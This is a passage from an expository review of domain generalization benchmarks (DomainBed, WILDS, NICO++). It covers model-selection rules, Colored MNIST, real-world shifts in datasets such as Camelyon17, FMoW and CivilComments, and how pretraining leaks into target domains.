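Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include oracle selection for comparison but say it is not a valid way to benchmark. They allow it only 20 evaluations on the target domain, one per hyperparameter setting, and only at the end of training, so it can't also choose when to stop training. An oracle score can be too high because selection uses target data, or too low because of these limits.

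### ERM against its rivals

DomainBed became known for finding that ERM did about as well as the other methods. In the 2020 version, under training-domain validation, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets. CORAL scored highest at 67.2%, followed by Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, at 67.1%. GroupDRO was last at 65.5%, mostly because of DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% compared with ERM's 41.2%.

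The table gives average accuracy in per cent for both versions, with the best rival under each rule.

| Selection rule | ERM, 2020 | Best rival, 2020 | ERM, 2021 | Best rival, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 66.6 | 67.5 (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 63.2 | 65.0 (CORAL) |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 68.7 | 69.2 (CORAL) |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) write that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any model-selection rule, but in their own table CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out. They also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level, which is the safer way to state the finding. With three repeats, though, such a test would miss a small real gain, so it doesn't show that the methods are equal. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise practitioners to use ERM or CORAL.

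The ranking of the competing algorithms is also unstable. MMD averaged 66.8% under training-domain validation in 2020 and 63.3% in 2021. About two thirds of the fall came from DomainNet, where its score dropped from 39.4% to 23.4% (standard error 9.5 points). Most of the rest came from Terra Incognita, with a drop from 49.3% to 42.2%.

The hyperparameter search is one reason for the near-tie. Many methods add a penalty to ERM and behave like ERM when the penalty's weight is small. If the penalty hurts performance on a dataset, a good selection rule will pick a weight close to zero, so a tie with ERM may mean that the penalty had almost no effect.

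ERM also beat the best published average on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison in the 2020 version, for example with 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. By 2021 a newer method had overtaken it on PACS, with 87.8% against 85.5%. Much of ERM's strength came from the network. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 on the five datasets without digits, ERM's average over all seven datasets rose by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead over ERM in the same paper. Random changes to the images added only 0.5 points.

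Averages over target domains also hide large differences between them. In 2020, ERM's accuracy on DomainNet ranged from 12.8% on quick drawings to 60.6% on photos, and on VLCS it was 97.6% on Caltech101 and 63.3% on LabelMe. These differences are many times larger than those between methods, so a developer learns little from the average about how a model will perform in a particular new domain.

### Colored MNIST under each rule

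Colored MNIST is the clearest case where the model-selection rule determines the result. A quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that classifies perfectly by shape scores 75% in every domain. DomainBed holds out each of the three domains in turn, not just the reversed one, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 results are given below in per cent.

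| Hidden domain | ERM, training-domain | IRM, training-domain | ERM, leave-one-out | IRM, leave-one-out | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees 90% | 72.7 | 72.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| Colour agrees 80% | 73.2 | 73.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| Colour agrees 10% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 65.2 |
| Mean | 52.0 | 51.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

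When the reversed domain is hidden, a model that uses only colour is right for 90% of one source domain and 80% of the other, or 85% overall. A model that uses only shape gets 75%. Training-domain validation therefore selects the colour model, which then scores 10% in the target domain. IRM is designed to avoid relying on colour, but this selection rule discards any run in which it succeeds. When either of the other domains is hidden, the reversed domain is among the sources. Colour then agrees with the label about half the time in the pooled data, so even ERM has to learn shape, and it comes close to the 75% ceiling.

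Oracle selection uses the same 20 training runs, and the IRM models it selects score 65.2% on average in the reversed domain. Almost all of IRM's gain, from 51.8% to 70.2%, comes from this domain. Some of the IRM runs had therefore learned to use shape, but the developer could not have identified them from the source accuracies. The best choices for ERM reached only 30.0%, so IRM's training did make a difference.

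Leave-one-domain-out validation gives the worst results of all, although it seems like the natural remedy. When the reversed domain is held out for the final test, validation trains on the 90% domain and tests on the 80% one, then swaps them. A model that relies on colour averages 85% and passes. When the 90% domain is held out, validation instead penalises reliance on colour. A colour model scores 10% when trained on the 80% domain and tested on the reversed one, and 20% when the two are swapped. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so this selection rule will tend to favour settings under which the network learns almost nothing.

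The scores fit this reading well. Two chance-level scores of 50% and one score of 10% average 36.7%, and in the 2021 version eight of the fourteen methods, including ERM, scored between 36.5% and 36.9% under this rule. These scores reflect the use of this selection rule with only two source domains, rather than the methods themselves.

Colored MNIST also distorts the overall averages, since it is one of only seven datasets. In the 2020 results with oracle selection, IRM averaged 69.2% and ERM 68.9%, but IRM trailed ERM by 1.8 points over the other six datasets. Replacing training-domain validation with leave-one-domain-out validation lowers ERM's average by 3.2 points, but by only 0.8 points when Colored MNIST is excluded.

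### Whether to select with target data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked researchers to label oracle results as such, to limit access to the target domain, and never to compare an oracle score with that of a baseline tuned without oracle selection. Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) favour oracle selection in *Moment Alignment*, putting oracle results in the main text and results under training-domain validation in an appendix. They argue that oracle selection is more realistic because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little target data. They also argue that if the target differs from the sources, validation data from the sources can't be expected to identify the model that will do best in the target.

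The first reason is right about good practice, since a hospital that buys a diagnostic model should try it on its own patients before relying on it. But a hospital with labelled patients can also train on them, which changes the problem, and the fair comparison is then with methods that do so. DomainBed's oracle also uses a lot of labelled data. It takes a fifth of the target domain, which is about 500 images per domain in PACS, 1,200 in Terra Incognita and almost 20,000 in DomainNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried a smaller oracle set and gave it up because the results varied too much. With 50 labelled images and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 points, more than the difference between most settings worth considering. "Some small-scale data" would often reveal a failure as severe as the 10% accuracy on Colored MNIST, but it would seldom be enough to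 choose among twenty decent models.

*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that supports the second reason in the extreme case. If two versions of a model disagree on a single input, someone could construct a target that contains only that input, with whichever label makes the chosen version wrong. No rule that sees only source data can therefore always pick the best model when targets are unrestricted. Real targets are less extreme. For ERM in the 2020 results, moving from training-domain validation to the oracle raised the score by 5.5 points on Terra Incognita and 1.4 on PACS, and changed it by 0.4 points or less on VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet. Source data are a poor guide for choosing a model on Colored MNIST, a fairly poor one for the new camera locations in Terra Incognita, and good enough for most of the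 other datasets.

Chen and colleagues' results show how the selection rule and the choice of datasets together affect a comparison. Their method, which matches the first and second derivatives of the loss across domains, averaged 71.5% on five of the datasets under oracle selection, compared with 69.2% for ERM. About two thirds of that lead comes from Colored MNIST (62.5% against 54.5%), the dataset on which access to the target domain matters most. They present the experiments as a proof of concept and do not claim to outperform existing methods.

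Liu and colleagues stay with source data and ask more of them than accuracy. A training run leaves behind a series of checkpoints, copies of the network saved at intervals, and several of these usually have almost the same source accuracy. Their rule works in three steps:

1. Keep every checkpoint whose accuracy on the source validation data is within 0.5 percentage points of the best.
2. For each of these, compute two errors on the same data: the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a low probability for the correct label, and the class-wise calibration error, which measures how far the stated probabilities for each class are from the observed frequencies. Rescale both to run from 0 to 1 among the remaining checkpoints.
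3. Choose the checkpoint whose larger rescaled error is smallest.

They chose the two error measures and the 0.5-point margin on PACS, then tested the rule on 360 training runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, with ERM, CORAL, GroupDRO, IRM and V-REx. Using the rule instead of choosing by accuracy alone lowered their measure of overall calibration error in the target from 2.77 to 2.48 on Office-Home and from 9.10 to 8.90 on Terra Incognita. Target accuracy rose by 0.21 points on average, but the 95% interval runs from −0.06 to +0.50, so there may be no gain. Of all 540 runs, including those on PACS, 76 lost at least one point of target accuracy.

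The accuracy filter in step 1 is essential. When Liu and colleagues chose Office-Home checkpoints by overall calibration error alone, they ended up with the untrained network in 94.4% of runs. That network is right only about 2.5% of the time, but it is well calibrated because its confidence is similarly low. With the filter, the method gives somewhat better calibrated probabilities for little extra effort. It doesn't solve the Colored MNIST problem, because a model that relies on shape would fall outside the 0.5-point margin and be excluded before step 2.

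### Scores in 2026

Researchers still use DomainBed in 2026, but there is no single current score to quote because papers now differ in the network, datasets, number of hyperparameter settings and selection rule they use. DomainBed was meant to remove these differences.

The choice of network, or backbone, has the most visible effect on scores. Chen and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and tried 5 settings per method instead of the original protocol's 20. Under oracle selection, their ERM scored 80.2% on PACS and 36.5% on Terra Incognita. With the same method, data and selection rule, ResNet-50 scored 86.7% and 53.0% in 2021. The ranking of methods also changed. On the five datasets that Chen and colleagues used, CORAL was 0.3 points ahead of ERM in 2021 and 0.5 points behind it in 2025.

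With checkpoints chosen by source accuracy, Liu and colleagues' five methods together averaged 80.7% on PACS, 60.9% on Office-Home and 42.7% on Terra Incognita. These averages are lower than the 2021 figures, as expected for means over every hyperparameter draw rather than scores for the best of 20.

Many papers now leave out the two digit datasets. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025), for example, reports results on the other five, where its optimiser, a rule for updating the network's weights, outperformed established ones. The omission is defensible, since rotated digits are nearly solved at 98% accuracy and coloured digits mostly test the selection rule, but it changes the average accuracy. Leaving the digit datasets out of the 2021 results gives averages of 63.3% for ERM and 64.6% for CORAL, which widens CORAL's lead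 from 0.9 to 1.3 points.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, report the best accuracy so far on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. Their method measures how badly the features violate the conditions behind DANN, C-DANN and IRM, and gives most weight to the condition that the features can satisfy while still predicting the label, so no single invariance has to be chosen in advance. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, keep a pretrained network fixed and train only the classifier on top of it, against an adversary that constructs plausible target domains. On the reversed domain of Colored MNIST they reach 76%, about what a classifier that identified digits perfectly by shape would score, while ERM, IRM, GroupDRO, V-REx, CORAL and Mixup all stay near 10%. They describe their results on PACS and Office-Home as competitive.

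Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also write that existing methods still do not consistently improve on ERM under a uniform protocol, citing the 2021 benchmark papers rather than a new measurement. New methods can still regularly set record scores because each is tested with its own choice of backbone, datasets and hyperparameter search. A record under those conditions is weak evidence of how the method would perform under different ones. Comparing two DomainBed scores is probably worthless unless both come from the same backbone and the same selection rule.

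### Accuracy and nothing else

The standard DomainBed report gives accuracy for each target domain, each dataset and the whole suite. It does not include group-level metrics, such as accuracy for the worst-off group or the gap in error rates between groups. Users would need to collect more data to compute these, because the images come with a label and a domain but no sensitive attribute. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write in the 2020 version's broader impact statement that models which discard spurious correlations should be fairer as well as safer, which is a reasonable hope but not one their benchmark can test.

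Average accuracy can hide an improvement in the worst group. Chen and colleagues tested their method outside DomainBed, on the CelebA hair-colour task with the same four groups that Sagawa and colleagues used. Its average accuracy was lower than ERM's (77.9% against 78.8%), but its worst-group accuracy was higher (74.2% against 72.2%). A report in DomainBed's format would have shown only the lower average accuracy.

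## Testing on shifts recorded in real use with WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS* from ten datasets whose domains come from real applications, such as hospitals, wildlife cameras, countries and shoppers, whereas DomainBed's domains are mostly image styles and altered digits. They chose the tasks, test domains and metrics with specialists in each field. Most of the datasets have far more domains than DomainBed's three to six. Camelyon17 has only 5 hospitals, but iWildCam has 323 cameras and the molecule dataset has 120,084 scaffolds, which are families of molecules with a similar structure.

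| Dataset | Task | Domain | Metric | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photo | Camera | Macro F1 | Unseen domains |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue | Hospital | Average accuracy | Unseen domains |
| RxRx1 | Name the genetic treatment given to cells | Experimental batch | Average accuracy | Unseen domains |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict 128 laboratory results for a molecule | Scaffold | Average precision | Unseen domains |
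| GlobalWheat | Find the wheat heads in a field photo | Place and time | Accuracy, averaged over photo sessions | Unseen domains |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Demographic identity mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | Subpopulation |
| FMoW | Classify land use from a satellite image | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | Both |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from a satellite image | Country, urban or rural | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | Both |
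| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Reviewer | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | Both |
| Py150 | Complete Python code | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | Both |

The metrics in WILDS depend on how the models would be used. Macro F1, for example, combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. This is useful because ecologists often care most about rare species.

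WILDS also fixes which domains are used for training and which for testing, whereas DomainBed holds out each domain in turn. Where the test domains are unseen, a separate set of labelled domains, such as a fourth hospital, is used to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. This adds a fourth model selection rule to DomainBed's three, and Koh and colleagues found that it gave test results at least as good as those from validation on source data.

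Koh and colleagues included only datasets in which the shift lowers performance substantially. They rejected several real shifts that did little harm, including changes of weather and location in a driving dataset, so WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often real shifts lower performance substantially.

### How much of a drop the shift causes

A model can score lower in a new domain because the examples there are harder. On GlobalWheat, a model trained with ERM on photos of European fields scored 77.1% on new photos from the same sessions and 51.2% on photos from other continents. Some of this drop may be due to dense planting, which makes wheat heads harder to tell apart, and even a model trained on dense fields might struggle.

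To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues hold the test data fixed and change the training data. Write $\mathrm{Acc}(A \to B)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on $A$ and tested on $B$, with $S$ for source and $T$ for target. The usual comparison is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S \to S) - \mathrm{Acc}(S \to T)$$

and theirs, which they call mixed-to-test, is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S{+}T \to T) - \mathrm{Acc}(S \to T)$$

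For GlobalWheat, WILDS swapped half of the photos from each test session into the training set, which stayed the same size. On the remaining half, the mixed model scored 63.3% and the original model 49.6%. By this measure, the shift lowers the score by 13.7 points, about half of the apparent drop. The true effect may be somewhat larger, since the mixed model has to fit both sets of fields.

The comparison needs many labelled examples from the target, so WILDS uses it for only four datasets. For iWildCam, Camelyon17 and Py150, the in-distribution score comes from source data. For CivilComments and Amazon, it is the average over everyone, and WILDS compares the worst-off group or reviewer with that average.

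After a similar check, Koh and colleagues left a dataset of pedestrian stops by New York City police out of WILDS. The task is to predict whether someone stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon has one. Models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training on those groups or locations alone did not reduce the disparity. Koh and colleagues concluded that distribution shift was not the cause and suspect noisier data, perhaps a result of biased policing. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the disparity, because the Black and Hispanic pedestrians for whom the models did worst made up more than 90% of the stops.

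### Camelyon17: tumours in an unseen hospital

Camelyon17 consists of about 450,000 image patches cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model has to tell whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue, as it does in half of them. Hospitals stain tissue differently, which is probably the main difference between the domains. Three hospitals supply the training data and a fourth the validation data. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth for testing because its patches look least like the others.

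ERM scored 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% in the validation hospital and 70.3% in the test hospital. The first figure is slightly inflated because those patches come from the same slides as the training patches, but most of the drop seems to come from the change of hospital. When Koh and colleagues added one slide from the test hospital to the training data, accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

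The 70.3% is an average over ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Results at the fourth hospital, used for validation, also predicted results at the fifth, used for testing, poorly. A developer who chose a method by its validation score would have picked CORAL or IRM, which tied for first at 86.2% but had the two lowest test scores, 59.5% and 64.2% respectively. ERM had the highest test score despite coming last in validation.

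Camelyon17 can't be used to study fairness because its metadata lists the hospital and slide for each patch but no demographic information about the patient. Even with that information, ten slides per hospital would be too few to compare groups.

### FMoW: land use in later years

In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), the task is to identify the type of building or land use in a satellite image, out of 62 categories. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. All five world regions appear in both, so only the years are unseen. The table gives ERM's accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, on test images from the training years and from the later years.

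| Region | Before 2013 | 2016 and later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |
| All images | 59.7 | 53.0 | −6.7 |

(Koh and colleagues' introductory illustration has slightly different figures, 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa.)

These results show the problem from the invented hospital example in real data. Overall accuracy falls by only 6.7 points, while accuracy in Africa falls by more than half. A developer who checked for regional fairness on images from the training years would have found accuracy almost 8 points higher in Africa than in the Americas and had no reason to worry, but in the later images it is 23 points lower.

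The cause is only partly clear. When Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018, worst-region accuracy rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, so the passage of time accounts for much of the failure. The small number of training images from Africa is unlikely to fully explain the rest, because even fewer come from Oceania, which has the highest accuracy in the later years. Africa also has a different mix of buildings, with fewer recreational facilities and more single homes. However, Koh and colleagues found no similarly large change in the mix between the earlier and later years, so it is hard to see how the mix alone could produce a sudden drop.

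PovertyMap shows a milder version of the same pattern. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth fell from 0.82 in countries seen in training to 0.78 in unseen countries. Among rural places, it fell from 0.57 to 0.46. Much of the overall correlation comes from distinguishing urban from rural places, which remains fairly easy in unseen countries.

### CivilComments: toxicity across demographic identities

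CivilComments contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, and others marked which of eight demographic identities it mentioned. A classifier can learn to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity and flag harmless comments about groups such as gay or Black people. Koh and colleagues therefore split the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic ones, which gives 16 overlapping groups. They score a model by its accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

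ERM classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% in its worst group. Most comments are non-toxic, and ERM tends to miss the toxic ones. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often in training raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points. GroupDRO, with groups defined by toxicity and by whether the comment mentions a Black identity, reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.0%. Balanced sampling therefore achieved nearly all of GroupDRO's gain over ERM without using any demographic information.

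Koh and colleagues also report accuracy by identity for a GroupDRO model that balances only toxic and non-toxic comments. The table shows these accuracies as error rates and adds the share of toxic comments in the test data.

| Identity mentioned | Comments that are toxic | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9.4% | 7.4% | 30.8% |
| Female | 13.8% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
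| Other religions | 14.9% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Male | 15.4% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| White | 28.2% | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Black | 31.5% | 27.8% | 20.4% |

The second and third columns show that the model tends to wrongly flag a larger share of the harmless comments about an identity when more of the comments about that identity are toxic. This is what one would expect if the model treats a mention of the identity as evidence of toxicity. The false-positive rate is 27.8% for comments that mention Black people and 7.4% for those that mention Christians, a difference of 20.4 points. The difference between comments about Black and White people is only 1.2 points.

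Worst-group accuracy doesn't show any of this. In the table, the worst group is toxic comments that mention Christians, 30.8% of which the model fails to flag. The metric treats missing a toxic comment and flagging a harmless one as equally bad, and reflects only whichever error is more frequent. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a real moderation system might weight the two errors differently. They add that even equal error rates wouldn't show whether the model is fair, since annotators may disagree more about comments that mention some identities than others.

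### FMoW and CivilComments as fairness tests

FMoW and CivilComments partly test fairness, because they score a model on the group where it performs worst, but neither combines an unseen domain with demographic groups. FMoW tests on unseen years, and its groups are world regions. CivilComments has demographic groups, but its test comments come from the same platform and period as its training comments and differ only in the articles they were posted on. The demographic groups are based on who a comment mentions, not who wrote it, so a model that performs equally well on all eight could still do badly on comments written in a minority dialect.

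Neither score measures the gap between regions, either. A model with 32.3% accuracy in every region would get the same FMoW score as ERM, although its accuracy would be equally low everywhere. Readers can calculate the gap from the accuracies by region. For ERM, the difference between the best and worst regions grew from 11.5 points in the training years to 26.8 points later. Unlike the gap, worst-group accuracy is a score that a developer can't improve by making the model worse for everybody else. It would be sensible to report both the gap and worst-group accuracy.

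### The first baselines

Koh and colleagues compared three of the methods described earlier with ERM. All figures in the table below are percentages, except those for PovertyMap, which are correlations. The first column gives ERM's in-distribution score.

| Dataset | ERM, in-distribution | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
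| RxRx1 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 63.3 | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

ERM has the best out-of-distribution score on eight of the ten datasets, though its lead on FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon is within the noise. The clear exception is CivilComments, the only pure subpopulation shift, where CORAL and IRM gain because Koh and colleagues combined them with balanced sampling. On most datasets, the hyperparameter search selected the smallest available penalty weight for CORAL and IRM, which suggests that a larger penalty would have done more harm.

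Koh and colleagues hoped that later methods would make better use of the many training domains. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, give a reason to doubt that more domains always help a method that aligns all of them. Each new domain adds penalties that can't be negative, so the best achievable value of the objective cannot improve. If the features have to look alike in every domain, the network must also discard anything that predicts the label in some domains but not in others. In their experiments with a fixed training budget, target accuracy rose and then declined as they added source domains. They propose aligning only subsets of the domains.

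### WILDS 2.0: adding unlabelled data

Labels often take more work to obtain than the data itself. A hospital accumulates slides in its normal work, but a pathologist has to mark the tumours. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets and left the labelled data and metrics unchanged. Some of the new examples come from the target domains. A method that trains on those is doing domain adaptation, so its score isn't comparable with that of a method trained without them.

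The results were mixed. On Camelyon17, the largest single gain needed no unlabelled data at all. Randomly altering the training images, including their colours, raised ERM from 70.8% to 82.0%, probably because the colour changes imitate differences in staining. Two methods that used unlabelled slides from the test hospital did better still:

- Noisy Student reached 86.7%. It trains a network on the labelled data, uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled data, and trains a new network on both.
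- SwAV reached 91.4%. It first learns features from the unlabelled images by grouping similar ones together, and only then trains on the labels.

DANN, which used the same unlabelled slides, fell to 68.4%. On FMoW, Noisy Student raised worst-region accuracy from 34.8% to 37.8%. ERM reached 58.7% when trained on the same additional images with their true labels, so the images contain a lot of information that the methods did not extract without labels.

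On the other six datasets, no method clearly beat ERM. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 66.6% for ERM with balanced classes and 66.9% for the best alternative. Even training with the true labels of the extra comments raised it only to 69.4%, so the remaining problem is probably not a shortage of data. Sagawa and colleagues also checked that their implementations worked by training on photos and testing on sketches from DomainNet, where every method except CORAL beat ERM. A method's success on the shift from photos to sketches is evidently a poor guide to how it will do on satellite images or molecules.

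These scores date from 2021 and serve as baselines for newer methods. Koh and colleagues set up a public leaderboard with two rankings. The main one is for methods that use only the supplied data and standard networks, and the other is for methods that use outside data or other architectures. As with DomainBed, scores are comparable only if they share a set-up, which here means the same ranking and the same kind of unlabelled data.

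### NICO++ and the size of a shift

WILDS takes shifts as they occur, so a researcher can't easily vary their size or tell covariate shift from concept shift. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, offer more control with about 232,000 photographs of 80 kinds of object, in ten shared contexts such as grass, water or dim light and ten more that are specific to each kind. They also propose a measure for each type of shift. Let $L_d(h, h')$ be the average disagreement between two classifiers in domain $d$, and let $f_S$ and $f_T$ be the true labelling rules in the source and target:

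$$M_{\mathrm{cov}} = \sup_{h, h'} \big| L_S(h, h') - L_T(h, h') \big|, \qquad M_{\mathrm{cpt}} = \max\big\{ L_S(f_S, f_T),\; L_T(f_S, f_T) \big\}$$

Covariate shift is large if some pair of classifiers agrees in one domain and disagrees in the other, which requires the images to differ. Concept shift is large if the same image would get different labels in the two domains. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good benchmark has much covariate shift and little concept shift, so that the task is hard but solvable. They report a covariate shift of 0.338 and a concept shift of 0.192 for NICO++, compared with 0.325 and 0.537 for PACS. In their standard test, which hides two contexts at a time, ERM averaged 77.4%, the best method (which averages network weights) 79.2%, and a network trained on data from the target contexts 89.3%. The concept-shift figure for PACS is doubtful, however. Nobody knows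 the true labelling rules, so Zhang and colleagues substitute one network trained on the source and another trained on the target. A change of style in PACS doesn't change the correct label, so the two networks probably disagree because each is bad at a style it has never seen. If so, the figure counts covariate shift a second time.

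## What a benchmark score shows about unseen environments

DomainBed and WILDS keep the target domain out of training, but researchers usually start from a network pretrained on a large collection such as ImageNet, which may include images much like those in the target domain. A high score may then come more from the pretraining than from what the model learned from the source domains.

### Targets that pretraining has already covered

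In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's useful knowledge comes from the source domains. They trained only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-50 on the source domains, leaving the pretrained features unchanged, and compared this with training the whole network, as DomainBed does. If the source domains supply the useful knowledge, training the whole network should give better results, because it draws more on them.

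The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven target domains. The last column is the Fréchet Inception distance from ImageNet, which compares the features that a standard network computes for two sets of images. A smaller distance means the images are more similar.

| Target domain | Last layer only | Whole network | Distance from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, photo | 79.7 | 75.7 | 57 |
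| Office-Home, art | 64.0 | 61.1 | 62 |
| Office-Home, product picture | 77.7 | 73.9 | 78 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 50.3 | 51.1 | 92 |
| PACS, art | 71.8 | 86.1 | 128 |
| PACS, cartoon | 53.8 | 80.4 | 149 |
| PACS, sketch | 45.9 | 77.1 | 210 |

In the three domains closest to ImageNet, the network did better when most of it was not trained on the source domains. On the PACS sketches, which look least like ImageNet, training the whole network raised the score by 31 points. A sketch score is therefore better evidence of generalisation from the source domains than a photo score, even though the photo score is usually higher.

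Yu and colleagues call this leakage of test data. They measured resemblance, though, and did not look for copies of the test images in ImageNet. They propose two changes to DomainBed's protocol:

- Start from random weights, or from a network pretrained without labels (self-supervised pretraining).
- Test each trained model on several target domains, so that one choice of hyperparameters has to work for all of them.

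With a network pretrained without labels, full training again scored higher on Office-Home than training a single layer, by 57.3% to 43.4%. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of less leakage. But features learned without labels may need more adjustment before a single layer can separate 65 classes, and the network was still trained on ImageNet's photos. The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage from leakage remains.

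The second change limits the gain from choosing hyperparameters on target data, known as oracle selection. On one half of NICO++, oracle selection beat selection on source data by 0.49 points with one test domain, 0.23 with two and 0.10 with three. On one half of DomainNet, the advantage fell only from 0.82 to 0.53 points.

Yu and colleagues then reran ten methods under the new protocol. With the self-supervised ResNet-50, Fishr, an invariance method, fell from third place to eighth, and RSC, which hides the network's most influential features during training, rose from seventh to second. SWAD, a weight-averaging method, came first under both protocols and with both kinds of network, and beat ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points. The other methods' changes in rank deserve less weight, since the methods ranked second to seventh with a vision transformer all scored between 71.6% and 72.0%.

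They also report that the new rankings agree better with a ranking of networks trained from scratch, with rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.60, compared with 0.26 for the old ranking. With only ten methods, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so these correlations are weak support for the new protocol.

The problem is larger with CLIP, a type of model that learns from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. The web has plenty of sketches and cartoons, so hardly any style in DomainBed is new to such a model. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked what predicts success after CLIP has been fine-tuned on the source domains. They first measured how closely each target image resembled its nearest neighbour among 400 million web images, and found only a fairly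 weak relation with accuracy. A much better predictor was the similarity, before fine-tuning, between the model's representation of the image $I$ and its representation of the correct label as text $T$ ("a photo of a dog"):

$$\mathrm{Alignment}(I, T) = \frac{\langle f_I(I), f_T(T) \rangle}{\| f_I(I) \|\, \| f_T(T) \|}$$

Accuracy after fine-tuning was close to perfect for images with high alignment and could be almost zero for those with low alignment. Teterwak and colleagues used the alignment score to split five DomainBed datasets into images that the pretrained model had already learned well and images that it hadn't. On the high-alignment images, recent methods sometimes beat a model trained on the target domain itself. On the low-alignment images, every method did poorly, and CLIPood, a recent method, did slightly worse than a combination of two older ones. Some images may have low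 alignment because their label is wrong, which no method could fix. Still, the pattern suggests that fine-tuning on the source domains teaches these models little that they can use in other domains.

The split measures how well the model learned an image, and an image can be hard to learn even if its style was common in pretraining. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* separates difficulty from exposure to the style by controlling the pretraining data. It uses two large subsets of a web collection, LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition, chosen so that the style of the test images is absent from pretraining. According to Teterwak and colleagues, this work showed that including the test domain in the pretraining data substantially affects performance.

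Yu and colleagues agree that a developer who only wants an accurate model, wherever that accuracy comes from, should use the strongest pretrained network available. But the benefit depends on whether the pretraining data also covers the developer's own environment. A web-trained model that recognises cartoons may have seen millions of them, but few or no tissue slides stained the way a particular hospital stains them.

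### When better source accuracy predicts better target accuracy

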